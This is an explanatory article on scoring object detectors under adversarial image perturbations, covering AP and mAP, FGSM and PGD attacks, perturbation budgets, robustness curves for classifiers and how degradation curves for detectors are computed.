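# Measuring how object detector robustness degrades across adversarial attack strengths

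## What does it mean to attack an object detector, and how is the damage scored?

An object detector is a model that finds and names the objects in an image. Given a photograph of a street, it outputs a list of rectangles, each with a category such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Self-driving cars, surveillance cameras and robots use detectors to locate the objects around them. An image classifier has the simpler job of outputting one category for the whole image.

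Classifiers and detectors both fail on deliberately altered images, even when the alteration is too small for a person to notice. The attacker works out how the model's output depends on each pixel, then shifts the pixels in the direction that most increases the model's error. This change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. Measuring how much a detector's performance drops requires a score for the quality of its output and a measure of how much the attacker could change the image. Detectors are harder to score than classifiers because they can go wrong in more ways.

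### From boxes to a score

*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes how detectors usually produce their final boxes. The network first generates a large number of candidate boxes, each with a position and size, a probability for every category, and an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object. The detector then discards candidates with low confidence and uses non-maximum suppression to thin out boxes that overlap heavily, so that one car yields one box. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain something, then classify and refine each proposal. One-stage detectors such as SSD and the YOLO family predict boxes and categories in a single pass.

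Scoring starts with test images on which people have marked the correct boxes. A predicted box almost never matches a marked one pixel for pixel, so evaluators use intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two boxes divided by the total area they cover. If two equal squares start out aligned and one is shifted sideways by a fifth of its width, they share 0.8 of a square and together cover 1.2, so their IoU is 0.67. A shift of a third of the width lowers it to 0.5, the usual threshold for a match on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of test images with 20 categories.

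A box that reaches the threshold and has the right category is a true positive (TP). Any other box is a false positive (FP), and so is a second box on the same object, because each marked object can match only once. An object without a matching box is a false negative (FN). The survey *Few-Shot Object Detection* (2024) gives two ratios based on these counts. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of the detector's boxes that are right. Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of real objects that the detector found.

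Both ratios depend on where one sets the confidence threshold. A low threshold lets more boxes through, so recall goes up and precision usually goes down. Average precision (AP) gets around the choice by using every threshold at once. Following the procedure in *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018), the evaluator takes one category, ranks all its detections by confidence, marks each as true or false, and works out precision and recall at every rank. Suppose the test images contain three dogs and the detector outputs four "dog" boxes:

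| Rank | Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.80 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0.60 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.50 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/3 |

AP is the area under the precision-recall curve. Evaluators first smooth the curve by taking, at each recall level, the highest precision the detector reaches at that recall or higher. In this example, the smoothed precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 2/3 and 0.75 from there to a recall of 1. The area is 2/3 × 1.00 + 1/3 × 0.75, or 0.917. Papers usually multiply AP by 100 and would report 91.7.

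Suppose an attack adds one false "dog" box with a confidence of 0.95 and changes nothing else. The false box goes to the top of the ranking, and precision at the next four ranks becomes 1/2, 2/3, 2/4 and 3/5. After smoothing, the area is 2/3 × 0.67 + 1/3 × 0.60, or 0.644. The detector has lost more than a quarter of its AP, although it still finds all three dogs in the same boxes as before. With a confidence of 0.10, the same false box would not have changed AP, because it would have ranked below the last dog. Deleting the dog at rank 4 instead would have left an AP of 0.667. One confident false box therefore lowers AP about as much as missing one dog in three, and the two errors can't be distinguished from the AP figure alone.

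Benchmarks differ slightly in how they calculate the area under the curve. The PASCAL VOC challenge of 2007 averaged precision at 11 recall levels, while MS COCO, a larger collection with 80 categories, uses 101, according to *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018). PASCAL VOC has since switched to using every data point, according to *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022). In the example with three dogs, 11 points give 0.909 and 101 points give 0.916. This difference is small compared with the damage most attacks do, but it could matter when comparing results that are within a point of each other. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* also warns that filling in the curve between recall levels is especially problematic for categories with very few examples. With only three dogs, for instance, each one accounts for a third of the curve.

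mAP is the mean of AP over all categories. On PASCAL VOC, it is normally computed at an IoU threshold of 0.5. COCO's main score also averages over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (Terven, Cordova-Esparza and colleagues, 2023) lists it alongside AP50 and AP75, which each use a single threshold. The choice of thresholds affects which kinds of damage can lower the score. The box shifted by a fifth of its width passes only four of COCO's ten thresholds, so an attack that only shifts boxes slightly could lower the COCO average substantially and leave AP50 unchanged.

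The names of these metrics are inconsistent across papers. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "AP" for the mean over categories at one IoU threshold and "mAP" for the average over thresholds. Other papers use "mAP" for either, so mAP values without a stated threshold are hard to interpret or compare.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

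Training a detector means adjusting its parameters until a loss function, which measures how far the output is from the correct answer, becomes small. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, define an attack as the reverse. The parameters θ stay fixed, and the attacker looks for the change δ to the image x that makes the loss as large as possible:

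maximise L(x + δ, θ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here y stands for the correct boxes and categories, and ε is the perturbation budget. Without a budget, the attacker could trivially succeed by painting the image grey.

The symbol ‖δ‖∞ is the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. An L∞ budget of 8 lets the attacker move every colour value in the image by up to 8 levels. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It limits the total but lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few values. A colour image of 300 × 300 pixels has 270,000 values. Shifting every one of them by 8 levels gives an L2 norm of about 4,160, while turning a single value from 0 to 255 gives an L2 norm of only 255. The order reverses under the L∞ norm, which is 8 for the faint change everywhere and 255, the maximum possible, for the single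 value. Neither norm tracks very closely what a person would notice, so some studies add perceptual measures.

Image files store colour values from 0 to 255, and many programs divide them by 255 before use. The same budget therefore appears in print as 8, 8/255 or 0.031, and the scales are easy to mix up. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used ε = 0.3 for handwritten digits and ε = 8 for small colour photographs. The 0.3 is on the scale from 0 to 1 and equals about 76 levels out of 255, more than nine times the budget for the photographs.

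The simplest way to spend a budget is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived from a linear model. Such a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum changes by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. No input has moved by more than ε, and yet the effect grows with the number of inputs, of which an image has a great many. Random noise of the same size does much less, because its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and takes one step:

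x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps. After each step, the attacker recomputes the gradient at the new image and moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the limit. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the budget. They tested three attacks, each with a budget of 8, on a classifier trained on attacked images to make it more robust. It labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Since ε only limits the change to the image, and the damage also depends on how hard the attacker searches, "attack strength" has to cover the number of steps as well as the budget.

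### Three losses, several kinds of failure

A classifier's loss concerns one label, while a detector's loss typically has three parts, which Winter and colleagues write out. The classification loss grows as the probability of the correct category falls. The localisation loss adds up the errors in a box's centre, width and height. The objectness loss penalises a low objectness score where there is an object and a high one where there is none.

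An attacker can target any of these, and Chow and colleagues built TOG, a family of PGD-style attacks that differ in what they target. To make objects vanish, the attacker changes the image to lower the objectness loss for an empty scene, which pushes all the objectness scores down. Raising that same loss produces boxes around objects that do not exist. To mislabel objects, the attacker swaps in a false category and keeps the correct boxes; in one of their examples, a stop sign is labelled an umbrella. The attacker can also raise all three losses together without choosing which kind of error results. When Chow and colleagues did that to four photographs, the detector missed both cats in one and reported false objects in the other three.

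A vanished object lowers recall in its category. A dog mislabelled as a cat counts as both a missed dog and a false cat, so it can lower AP in both categories. An invented box lowers the score by an amount that depends on its confidence, as in the example above. Winter and colleagues also mention attacks that slow the detector down by flooding non-maximum suppression with boxes, but mAP doesn't measure speed. To record one type of failure separately, Chow and colleagues also report attack success rates. For vanishing attacks, this rate is the share of originally detected objects that no box covers afterwards.

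An attack on one part of a detector's loss also damages other parts of its output. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, attacked an SSD detector that scored 72.1 mAP at IoU 0.5 on clean PASCAL VOC images. Attacking the classification loss alone cut mAP to 1.5, and attacking the localisation loss alone cut it to 0.0. They attribute this to the base network that classification and localisation share, where a perturbation that upsets one tends to upset the other, and to non-maximum suppression, which combines the two outputs. Naming the attacked loss therefore describes a study's method, but researchers still have to measure which failures followed.

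### What the attacker knows

Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters. An attack that uses full access to the target model is a white-box attack. An attacker without that access can compute a perturbation on another detector and hope it also works on the target, which is called a transfer attack. Some attacks fall in between; for example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters.

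Perturbations can do far less damage to other detectors than to the one they were computed on. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) computed perturbations on a Faster R-CNN and lowered its mAP from 58.70 to 3.61. The same perturbations lowered the mAP of a detector of the same design, trained on more images, from 61.07 to 22.15. The mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a different backbone, the part of the network that extracts image features, fell only from 69.14 to 66.01.

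Attacks don't necessarily transfer between detectors that share a backbone, either. Chow and colleagues found that perturbations from a Faster R-CNN lowered the mAP of an SSD detector with the same backbone only from 76.11 to 75.80, while perturbations from that SSD detector lowered a YOLOv3 model's mAP from 83.43 to 56.87. A high mAP under a transfer attack may therefore be due as much to a poor choice of source model as to the target's robustness.

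### From the first attacks to a standard budget

Xie and colleagues believed theirs was the first systematic study of the subject. Their algorithm, Dense Adversary Generation, assigns a random wrong category to every region the detector proposes, then alters the image along the gradient until the detector misclassifies every proposal or 150 rounds have passed. Because a detector generates new proposals for the altered image and may classify those correctly, they attacked about 3,000 proposals per image instead of the usual 300 or so. Their strongest Faster R-CNN fell from 72.07 to 3.36 mAP. As a control, they shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbations, which keeps the size of the changes but destroys their arrangement, and the same detector scored 71.97. I think this is the neatest early evidence that the harm comes from the arrangement of the changes.

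Xie and colleagues set no perturbation budget in advance. They ran the attack until it succeeded, then measured the size of the perturbation. For that strongest detector, the perturbation averaged 0.0017 on the scale from 0 to 1, less than half a level out of 255. This kind of result shows how small a change was enough to break the detector, but not how well the detector would have done under a smaller one.

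Two years later, Zhang and Wang adapted adversarial training, a defence in which a model learns from attacked images, from classifiers to detectors. They tested budgets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 with 20-step PGD. The ordinary SSD detector dropped from about 72 mAP to about 4 at a budget of 2, while the adversarially trained versions declined more gradually. Under an attack on the classification loss at a budget of 8, their preferred version scored 29.1 and the ordinary detector scored 1.5. On clean images, however, their version scored 48.0, compared with 72.1 for the ordinary detector.

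Zhang and Wang chose ε = 8 for the rest of their experiments. They judged from the altered images that the changes were noticeable but not very severe, so the attack was strong and the picture still resembled the original. This is a reasonable way to choose a value, but it has little to do with where detectors start to fail. Mądry and colleagues had already used 8 for their colour photographs, and Chow and colleagues used the same budget in 2020, written as 0.031. In Chow and colleagues' tests on PASCAL VOC, five detectors with clean mAP between 67.37 and 83.43 all fell to between 0.43 and 2.64. These scores are too close to zero to show whether some of the detectors would have resisted a weaker attack better than others.

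## Why test at several attack strengths instead of one?

Researchers first studied the drawbacks of testing at a single attack strength in image classifiers, where they are easier to see because each prediction is either right or wrong. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli recommended plotting a model's performance against attack strength. In their example, one of two hypothetical classifiers is more accurate on clean images but loses accuracy faster as the attack grows, so the other becomes the better choice under stronger attacks.

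They also gave the real example of a robot vision system that recognises 28 kinds of object, such as cups and detergents. One version rejected inputs that looked too unlike its training images. This helped against small perturbations but not larger ones, and it caused some extra mistakes when there was no attack. A test at a single low attack strength would have made the defence look better than it was.

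### The robustness curve

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, gave such plots a formal definition. Take a classifier and a norm, and let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong on input x. If the classifier already gets x wrong, d(x) is 0. Göpfert and colleagues plotted the share of inputs that fail at each budget, which rises with ε. Later work usually plots the share that survive:

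R(ε) = share of test inputs with d(x) > ε

Suppose five images have smallest successful perturbations of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 9 levels. The curve starts at R(0) = 0.8, the clean accuracy, because the classifier gets one image wrong without any attack. It falls to 0.6 at a budget of 2, 0.4 at 4 and 0.2 at 8, and reaches zero at 9. The curve can never rise, because a larger budget still allows every smaller change.

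The curve also depends on the norm. Göpfert and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier, switching between the L1 (sum of absolute changes), L2 and L∞ norms only stretches or compresses the curve horizontally. With a curved decision boundary, the shape can change too. They placed points at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola, so all the points fail at the same attack strength under the L2 norm. Under the other two norms, the same points fail in several steps. A curve for one norm therefore can't replace a curve for another.

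### Curves that cross

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, built a small example in which the choice of budget decides the winner. Two classifiers separate the same points perfectly, one with a smooth boundary and one with a squiggly boundary. These are their error rates under attack:

| Classifier | Error at ε | Error at 2ε |
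|---|---|---|
| Smooth boundary | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Squiggly boundary | 0 | 1 |

Half the points lie within ε of the smooth boundary and the rest lie more than 2ε away, so doubling the attack budget from ε to 2ε doesn't change that classifier's accuracy. Every point lies between ε and 2ε from the squiggly boundary, so the same change drops that classifier's accuracy from 100% to 0%. Testing only at ε would favor the squiggly boundary, while testing only at 2ε would favor the smooth one.

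Risse and colleagues also proved more generally that, for any two disjoint finite sets of budgets, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier has lower error at every budget in the first set and the other has lower error at every budget in the second. In their proof, the data lie on a line, and each classifier has a single cut-off point and makes no errors without an attack. The distances between the data points and the cut-offs are chosen so that the two error rates repeatedly overtake each other as the budget grows. Measured in units of a small fixed share of the data, one error rate rises through 1, 3, 5 and so on, while the other rises through 2, 4, 6 and so on.

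The theorem uses data constructed to show what is possible, so it doesn't measure how often real models swap places. Because the curves can't rise as the budget grows, testing at a few budgets also gives information about the budgets in between. If classifier A scores higher at a budget of 4 than classifier B does at a budget of 2, then A is ahead at every budget between 2 and 4.

Real classifiers do swap places, however. Risse and colleagues compared small networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. The table gives their error rates at three L∞ budgets, in levels out of 255:

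| Training method | Budget 1 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Robust loss | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Maximum margin with adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Maximum margin for two norms | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training ranks first at a budget of 1 and last among the four robust methods at a budget of 8. All three budgets are within the normal range for CIFAR-10 papers. It ranks last by only 0.01, but the gap between it and the robust loss is large and reverses as the budget grows. The networks were small and had high error rates, so the result may not hold for the strongest modern classifiers.

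Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, found that two better-known models swapped rank as the attack budget grew. Both were trained to resist L∞ perturbations of 8 levels, one with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and the other with a variant called TRADES. At a budget of 8, TRADES kept 56.8% accuracy under an iterative attack very similar to PGD, compared with 48.3% for the original method. TRADES was still ahead at a budget of 0.05, or about 13 levels, but behind at 0.15, or about 38 levels. It is debatable whether that reversal matters, because Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, observe that noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images completely unrecognisable, and 0.15 is not far below that.

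Dong and colleagues also recommend fixing the budget and plotting accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries to the model. Two defences may both fall to zero accuracy, but one that takes 100 steps to get there has resisted that attack for longer than one that takes 10. They found that the ranking of models can also change with the number of steps or queries. The ranking of attacks can change too, because an attack can do well at one budget and poorly at others, according to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025).

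A fixed test budget can also influence how people build models. Risse and colleagues point out that a training method could move the decision boundary just beyond the chosen budget and score well without making the model more robust in general. For one training method, they found curves that bend at about the training budget, on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, which they treat as a possible sign of such overfitting. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) likewise reports that robustness does not transfer when the training and test budgets differ. Testing at several budgets can reveal this problem, though it can't prevent it. Even so, Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget.

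### Thirty classifiers, ranked by the whole curve

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of the argument in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They attacked 30 classifiers built to be robust, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, testing each on 1,000 images under four norms. Their minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest perturbation that works instead of the most damaging one within a fixed budget. Running several such attacks and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each image gives an estimate of d(x), and sorting the images by that distance gives the whole curve. The true distances may be smaller than these estimates, so any error in the curve overstates robustness.

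Model rankings can change with the attack budget, which limits how much an attack may alter an image. One study ranked image classifiers at ten budgets with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Under the L2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking across those budgets. Under the L∞ norm, all 10 ImageNet models moved at least two places.

Scionis and colleagues then ranked the models without choosing a budget. For each model f, they computed the area under its robustness curve, which they call AUREC:

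AUREC(f) = ∫ R(ε; f) dε, from 0 to ε_def

They compared it with an imaginary best defence, the "defence frontier", which resists each image as well as the best model in the pool does on that image:

d*(x) = the largest d(x; f) over all models f in the pool

The upper limit ε_def is the smallest budget at which this imaginary defence fails on every image. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the ratio of the two areas:

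DOI(f) = AUREC(f) / AUREC of the frontier

A DOI of 1 means that no model in the pool did better on any image. The area under a robustness curve equals the average of the distances d(x). In the example with five images, both are 3.8 levels. The DOI is therefore the average size of the smallest perturbation that succeeds against a model, divided by the same average for the frontier. Carlini and colleagues had already suggested the mean or median distance as the most useful single number for attacks without a budget.

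An average can conceal the crossings that motivated the curve. For example, two images might lie 2 and 8 levels from one classifier's smooth boundary, and 5 levels each from another's squiggly one. These distances reproduce the error rates in Risse and colleagues' example at budgets of 3 and 6. Both classifiers average 5 levels, the frontier averages 6.5, and both get a DOI of 0.77. Someone who expects perturbations of up to 3 levels should choose the squiggly boundary, but the tied scores don't show this. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show where a model is strong, and advise users to look at the part of the curve that matters to them. The DOI avoids picking one budget, but giving equal weight to all budgets up to ε_def is also a choice.

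The index also depends on the pool. If a third classifier with distances of 10 and 2 joins the example, the frontier's average rises to 9 and the first two classifiers drop from 0.77 to 0.56, although neither has changed. Their order stays the same because every model's area is divided by the same number. Adding a stronger attack can change the order, because it may reduce the perturbations found for some models more than for others. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, though, the order was identical whether the attacks used 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes through the model per image.

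Under the L∞ norm, Scionis and colleagues report only one pair of models that swapped places at budgets above the reference budget, which is the one leaderboards use. At the reference budget for ImageNet, 4 levels, one model kept 54.1% accuracy and the other 45.3%. The weaker model was more accurate at larger budgets, and their DOIs were almost equal, at 0.750 and 0.741. On CIFAR-10, ranking the models by DOI instead of by accuracy at the L∞ reference budget moves none of them by more than two places. Some of the changes in rank also reflect tiny gaps in accuracy. The top two CIFAR-10 models at the reference budget differed by one image in 1,000.

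The L2 results support the case for curves much better. A CIFAR-10 model trained against L1 perturbations ranked 14th at the L2 reference budget but 3rd by DOI. Another, trained against three norms at once, rose from 15th to 7th. This suggests that a single budget is most misleading when models were trained against different kinds of attack, because their curves are then more likely to differ in shape. Differences in training can't be the whole explanation, because all ten ImageNet models were trained against L∞ perturbations and still changed places.

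### The case for a single budget

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known leaderboard for robust classifiers, with a fixed attack budget for each ranking. Under the L∞ norm, the budget is 8 pixel levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also has a ranking under the L2 norm, with a budget of 0.5 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Each new model gets one score comparable with more than 120 earlier evaluations, which makes progress easy to follow.

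Computing power is limited, and a good argument can be made for using it to run a stronger attack instead of testing more perturbation budgets. One model's developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.5%, and repeating one of its four attacks from 30 random starting points reduced it to 7.4%. A complete curve from the original, weak attack would have been less informative than one reliable point. Risse and colleagues themselves list the amount of computation required as a limitation of robustness curves.

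A fixed budget also keeps the test fair. Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should state which attacks a defence is meant to withstand, and that an attack outside those limits doesn't refute it. For example, failure at 30 levels doesn't refute a defence designed for 8. Croce and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark for using excessively large perturbations and for testing models under conditions they were not trained for.

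For classifiers, compute is now a weaker reason to test at only one strength. AutoAttack needed up to 7,566 passes per image to measure accuracy at one L2 budget, while Scionis and colleagues' least demanding set of attacks produced a whole curve with 4,000. AutoAttack was still slightly stronger at the L∞ reference budget. On 13 models that weren't used to choose the new attacks, it found accuracies 0.2 points lower on average, even when the new attacks had 12,000 passes.

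Fairness is a good reason to test every model at the same budget, but it doesn't explain why that budget should be 8 levels. Croce and colleagues took their budgets from earlier papers, which had chosen them so that the correct label would stay the same. That condition rules out very large budgets but permits all the smaller ones. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8 levels is unrealistically strong, because even simple methods can detect nearly all the altered images. Carlini and colleagues recommend both stating a budget and drawing a curve, and a leaderboard can rank models at one point while publishing the rest of the curve.

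### What carries over to detectors

The degradation curves of two detectors can cross, just as the robustness curves of two classifiers can. Imagine a test set with one object per image, and an attack that makes objects vanish without moving boxes or creating false ones. If a detector finds every object on the clean images with a precision of 1, its precision stays at 1 under attack, and AP equals recall, the share of objects still detected. Its degradation curve then shows this share at each attack strength, as a classifier's robustness curve shows the share of images still classified correctly.

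The comparison works less well for ordinary test images. An attack may remove three of the five cars in an image, so there is no single perturbation size at which the detector goes from right to wrong. AP also ranks the detections from all images together, so a confident false box in one photograph can lower the precision for objects in others. A distance like the one Xie and colleagues measured describes only total failure, not the partial damage that AP records.

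This makes a curve take more computation for detectors than for classifiers. For classifiers, a researcher can run a minimum-norm attack once, or search for the smallest successful budget image by image, as *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) does. Neither method gives a detector's AP at every budget. The straightforward alternative is to attack the whole test set again at each budget and recompute AP, so five budgets take about five times as much computation as one. Limited computing power is therefore a better excuse for testing a single budget in detector studies than in classifier studies. The area under an AP curve is still easy to calculate, but it no longer equals an average distance.

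Detector studies, however, have less reason to set that budget at 8. On the RobustBench leaderboard, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scores 0.0% at 8 levels and the best model scores 66.56%. The budget separates the models on the leaderboard because most of them were trained to withstand perturbations of about that size. It could also separate adversarially trained detectors such as Zhang and Wang's. But most detectors have had no such training, and Zhang and Wang's ordinary detector dropped to about 4 mAP at a budget of just 2. To tell ordinary detectors apart, researchers probably need to test at budgets below 2, where mAP has not yet fallen close to zero.

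Only measurements on detectors can show how often their robustness curves cross and whether they cross at attack budgets of interest. The classifier results suggest comparing detectors trained in different ways first. Those results are a poor guide to how often detectors with different architectures change rank, because detectors can fail in several ways and each kind of failure may begin at a different budget.

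## How is a degradation curve computed and summarised?

A degradation curve plots a detector's AP or mAP against attack strength. HEART library's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of a software library for testing models, recommends measuring performance as a function of attack effort, such as the size of the perturbation or the number of queries to the model. With the perturbation budget as the measure of effort, the procedure has six steps:

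1. Fix the detector, the test images, the attack's objective and the attacker's access to the model.
2. Choose the budgets, starting at zero, and space them closely where AP falls.
3. Compute a new attack on every image at every budget.
4. Run the detector on the attacked images and compute AP for each category, then mAP.
5. Repeat the measurement with random noise of the same size.
6. Resample the images to estimate the uncertainty of each point.

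### Details that move the curve

Keeping the detector constant across a curve includes keeping the image preprocessing constant. Winter and colleagues tested AFOG, an attack that resizes each image before altering it, on a detector called DETR. DETR scored 13.2 mAP at IoU 0.5 on the altered images at the attack's size, and 66.6 when the same images were resized back to their original dimensions. The height of a curve can therefore depend on which version of the images the evaluator uses.

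Clean and attacked performance have to be measured on the same images. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent et al., 2026) tested detectors on LARD, a dataset of simulated views of airport runways. Attacking all of the roughly 52,000 test images would have taken too long, so the study attacked a random 1,000. Clean mAP on this sample differed from clean mAP on the full set. Dividing an attacked score from the sample by a clean score from the full set would therefore mix the attack's effect with the difference between the two sets of images.

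The HEART library also separates performance on all samples from performance on samples the model got right before the attack. A degradation curve uses all samples, because a detector often gets some objects in an image right and others wrong.

The useful budgets may lie in a narrow range. In *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection*, Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) attacked a Faster R-CNN at seven strengths, doubling from 0.25 to 16 levels. On PASCAL VOC, AP was near zero at 4, so the last three points only confirmed that the detector had failed. A precaution that takes little compute is to try a doubling series on a few hundred images first, then add budgets where the curve is steep.

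Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so saving an image rounds away changes smaller than half a level, such as 0.25. Evaluators can still test budgets this small by passing the unrounded values straight to the network. The result describes how sensitive the network is, but an attacker who has to send an ordinary image file couldn't use that perturbation.

The effect of an L2 budget also depends on image size. Lébé and colleagues used images of 300 × 300 pixels for PASCAL VOC and 1024 × 1024 for LARD and for KITTI, a collection of street scenes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 1 spread evenly over the smaller image changes each value by about 0.49 on the 0–255 scale, compared with 0.14 for the larger image.

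The evaluator has to recompute the attack at each budget, because scaling down a perturbation made for 8 levels doesn't generally give the most damaging one for 2. The step size should also shrink with the budget. Görnhardt and colleagues took ten steps of a quarter of the budget each, so the attack could reach the limit at every strength. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) instead held the budget at 8 levels and plotted mAP against the number of steps, from 0 to 20, with a fixed step size of about 2.6 levels. That size is reasonable for a budget of 8, but it would exceed a budget of 1 on the first step.

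Lébé and colleagues chose between 40 and 100 steps, depending on the attack, so that each attack used its full budget on every model. Running one objective at seven budgets, with ten steps each, on the 4,952 PASCAL VOC test images requires about 347,000 gradient computations.

A degradation curve, like a classifier's robustness curve, can't rise if the attack always finds the most damaging perturbation. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) takes the fall in mAP with growing ε as a sign that its attack works as expected. This check is useful but lenient, because an attack that fails to converge can also produce a falling curve.

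The noise curve shows how much damage comes from the size of the change alone. Görnhardt and colleagues matched noise to attacks by the root mean square of the change:

ε = √( E‖r‖₂² / (H × W × C) )

Here r is the perturbation, E is the average over random draws, H and W are the image's height and width, and C is the number of colour channels. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 levels has a strength of 2 on this scale. An attack that can change each value by at most 2 levels has a strength of 2 or less, so the noise is at least as strong as the attack. On PASCAL VOC, noise up to a strength of 2 did not lower AP, while the attacks had already lowered it substantially. Noise also lowered AP at strengths of 4 and above.

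When the standard deviation of Gaussian noise equals the budget ε, about a third of its values exceed the L∞ limit. An evaluator can match an FGSM perturbation in both the L∞ and L2 norms by adding +ε or −ε at random to each pixel value. Xie and colleagues' shuffled perturbations are another good control.

### Why AP has no smallest perturbation per image

The smallest perturbation that fools a classifier on each image is enough to compute its whole robustness curve. This method doesn't work for a detector's AP, because AP depends on ranking the detections from all the images together.

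AP ranks the boxes from all images together, so the effect of attacking one image can depend on a false box in another. Suppose two photographs each show one dog. In the first, the detector outputs a correct box with a confidence of 0.90 and a false "dog" box with 0.80. In the second, it outputs one correct box with 0.85. Both correct boxes outrank the false one, so AP is 1. Now an attack on the second photograph lowers its box's confidence to 0.60 and changes nothing else. Scored alone, that photograph still has an AP of 1, because its only box is correct. In the joint ranking, the false box now comes before the second correct box. Precision at that correct box is 2/3, and AP drops to 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2/3, or about 0.833.

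Averaging the AP of single images gives a different metric. *Structured Label Inference for Visual Understanding* (2018), which deals with labelling images, defines the two averages separately:

- Per label: the mean over categories of the AP computed across all images.
- Per image: the mean over images of the AP computed within each image.

*Robust and Decomposable Average Precision for Image Retrieval* (2021) uses the term "decomposability gap" for the mean AP of separate batches minus the AP of the whole set. If each photograph in the dog example is a batch, the gap after the attack is 1 − 0.833, or 0.167.

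Images with several objects raise a further problem because an attack may spoil the detector's output for only some of them. Nguyen and colleagues write the correct output for an image with J objects as J rows, each with four box coordinates and a category. An evaluator could fix a confidence threshold and find the smallest perturbation that makes the detector lose each object. These perturbation sizes would give a curve of recall at that threshold, but AP also depends on the false boxes and how the boxes are ranked.

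Proving that a detector is robust is difficult for similar reasons. Lébé and colleagues explain that a guarantee must cover box positions, the matching of boxes to real objects, non-maximum suppression and categories. They describe a method called median smoothing that guarantees both coordinates and categories within an L2 budget, but its developers used 2,000 passes through the network for a single smoothed detection.

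### Separating missed objects from wrong names

mAP can fall because objects vanish, change category or compete with false boxes. Winter and colleagues report two more scores to help tell these failures apart. The first, AP-loc, is the AP obtained after merging all categories into one. A box around a dog counts as correct even if its label is "cat". The second is the Classification Success Ratio (CSR):

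CSR = (TP₁ + TP₂ + … + TP_C) / N_GT

C is the number of categories, TP_c is the number of objects of category c that the detector found and named correctly, and N_GT is the number of marked objects. For each marked object, the evaluator takes the most confident box that overlaps it enough and checks the box's category.

Imagine a detector that finds and names all ten objects in a test set without any false boxes. Three attacks would change its scores as follows:

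| Effect of the attack | AP-loc | CSR |
|---|---|---|
| Four objects vanish | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Four objects get the wrong category | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Four false boxes outrank all the correct ones | 0.71 | 1.00 |

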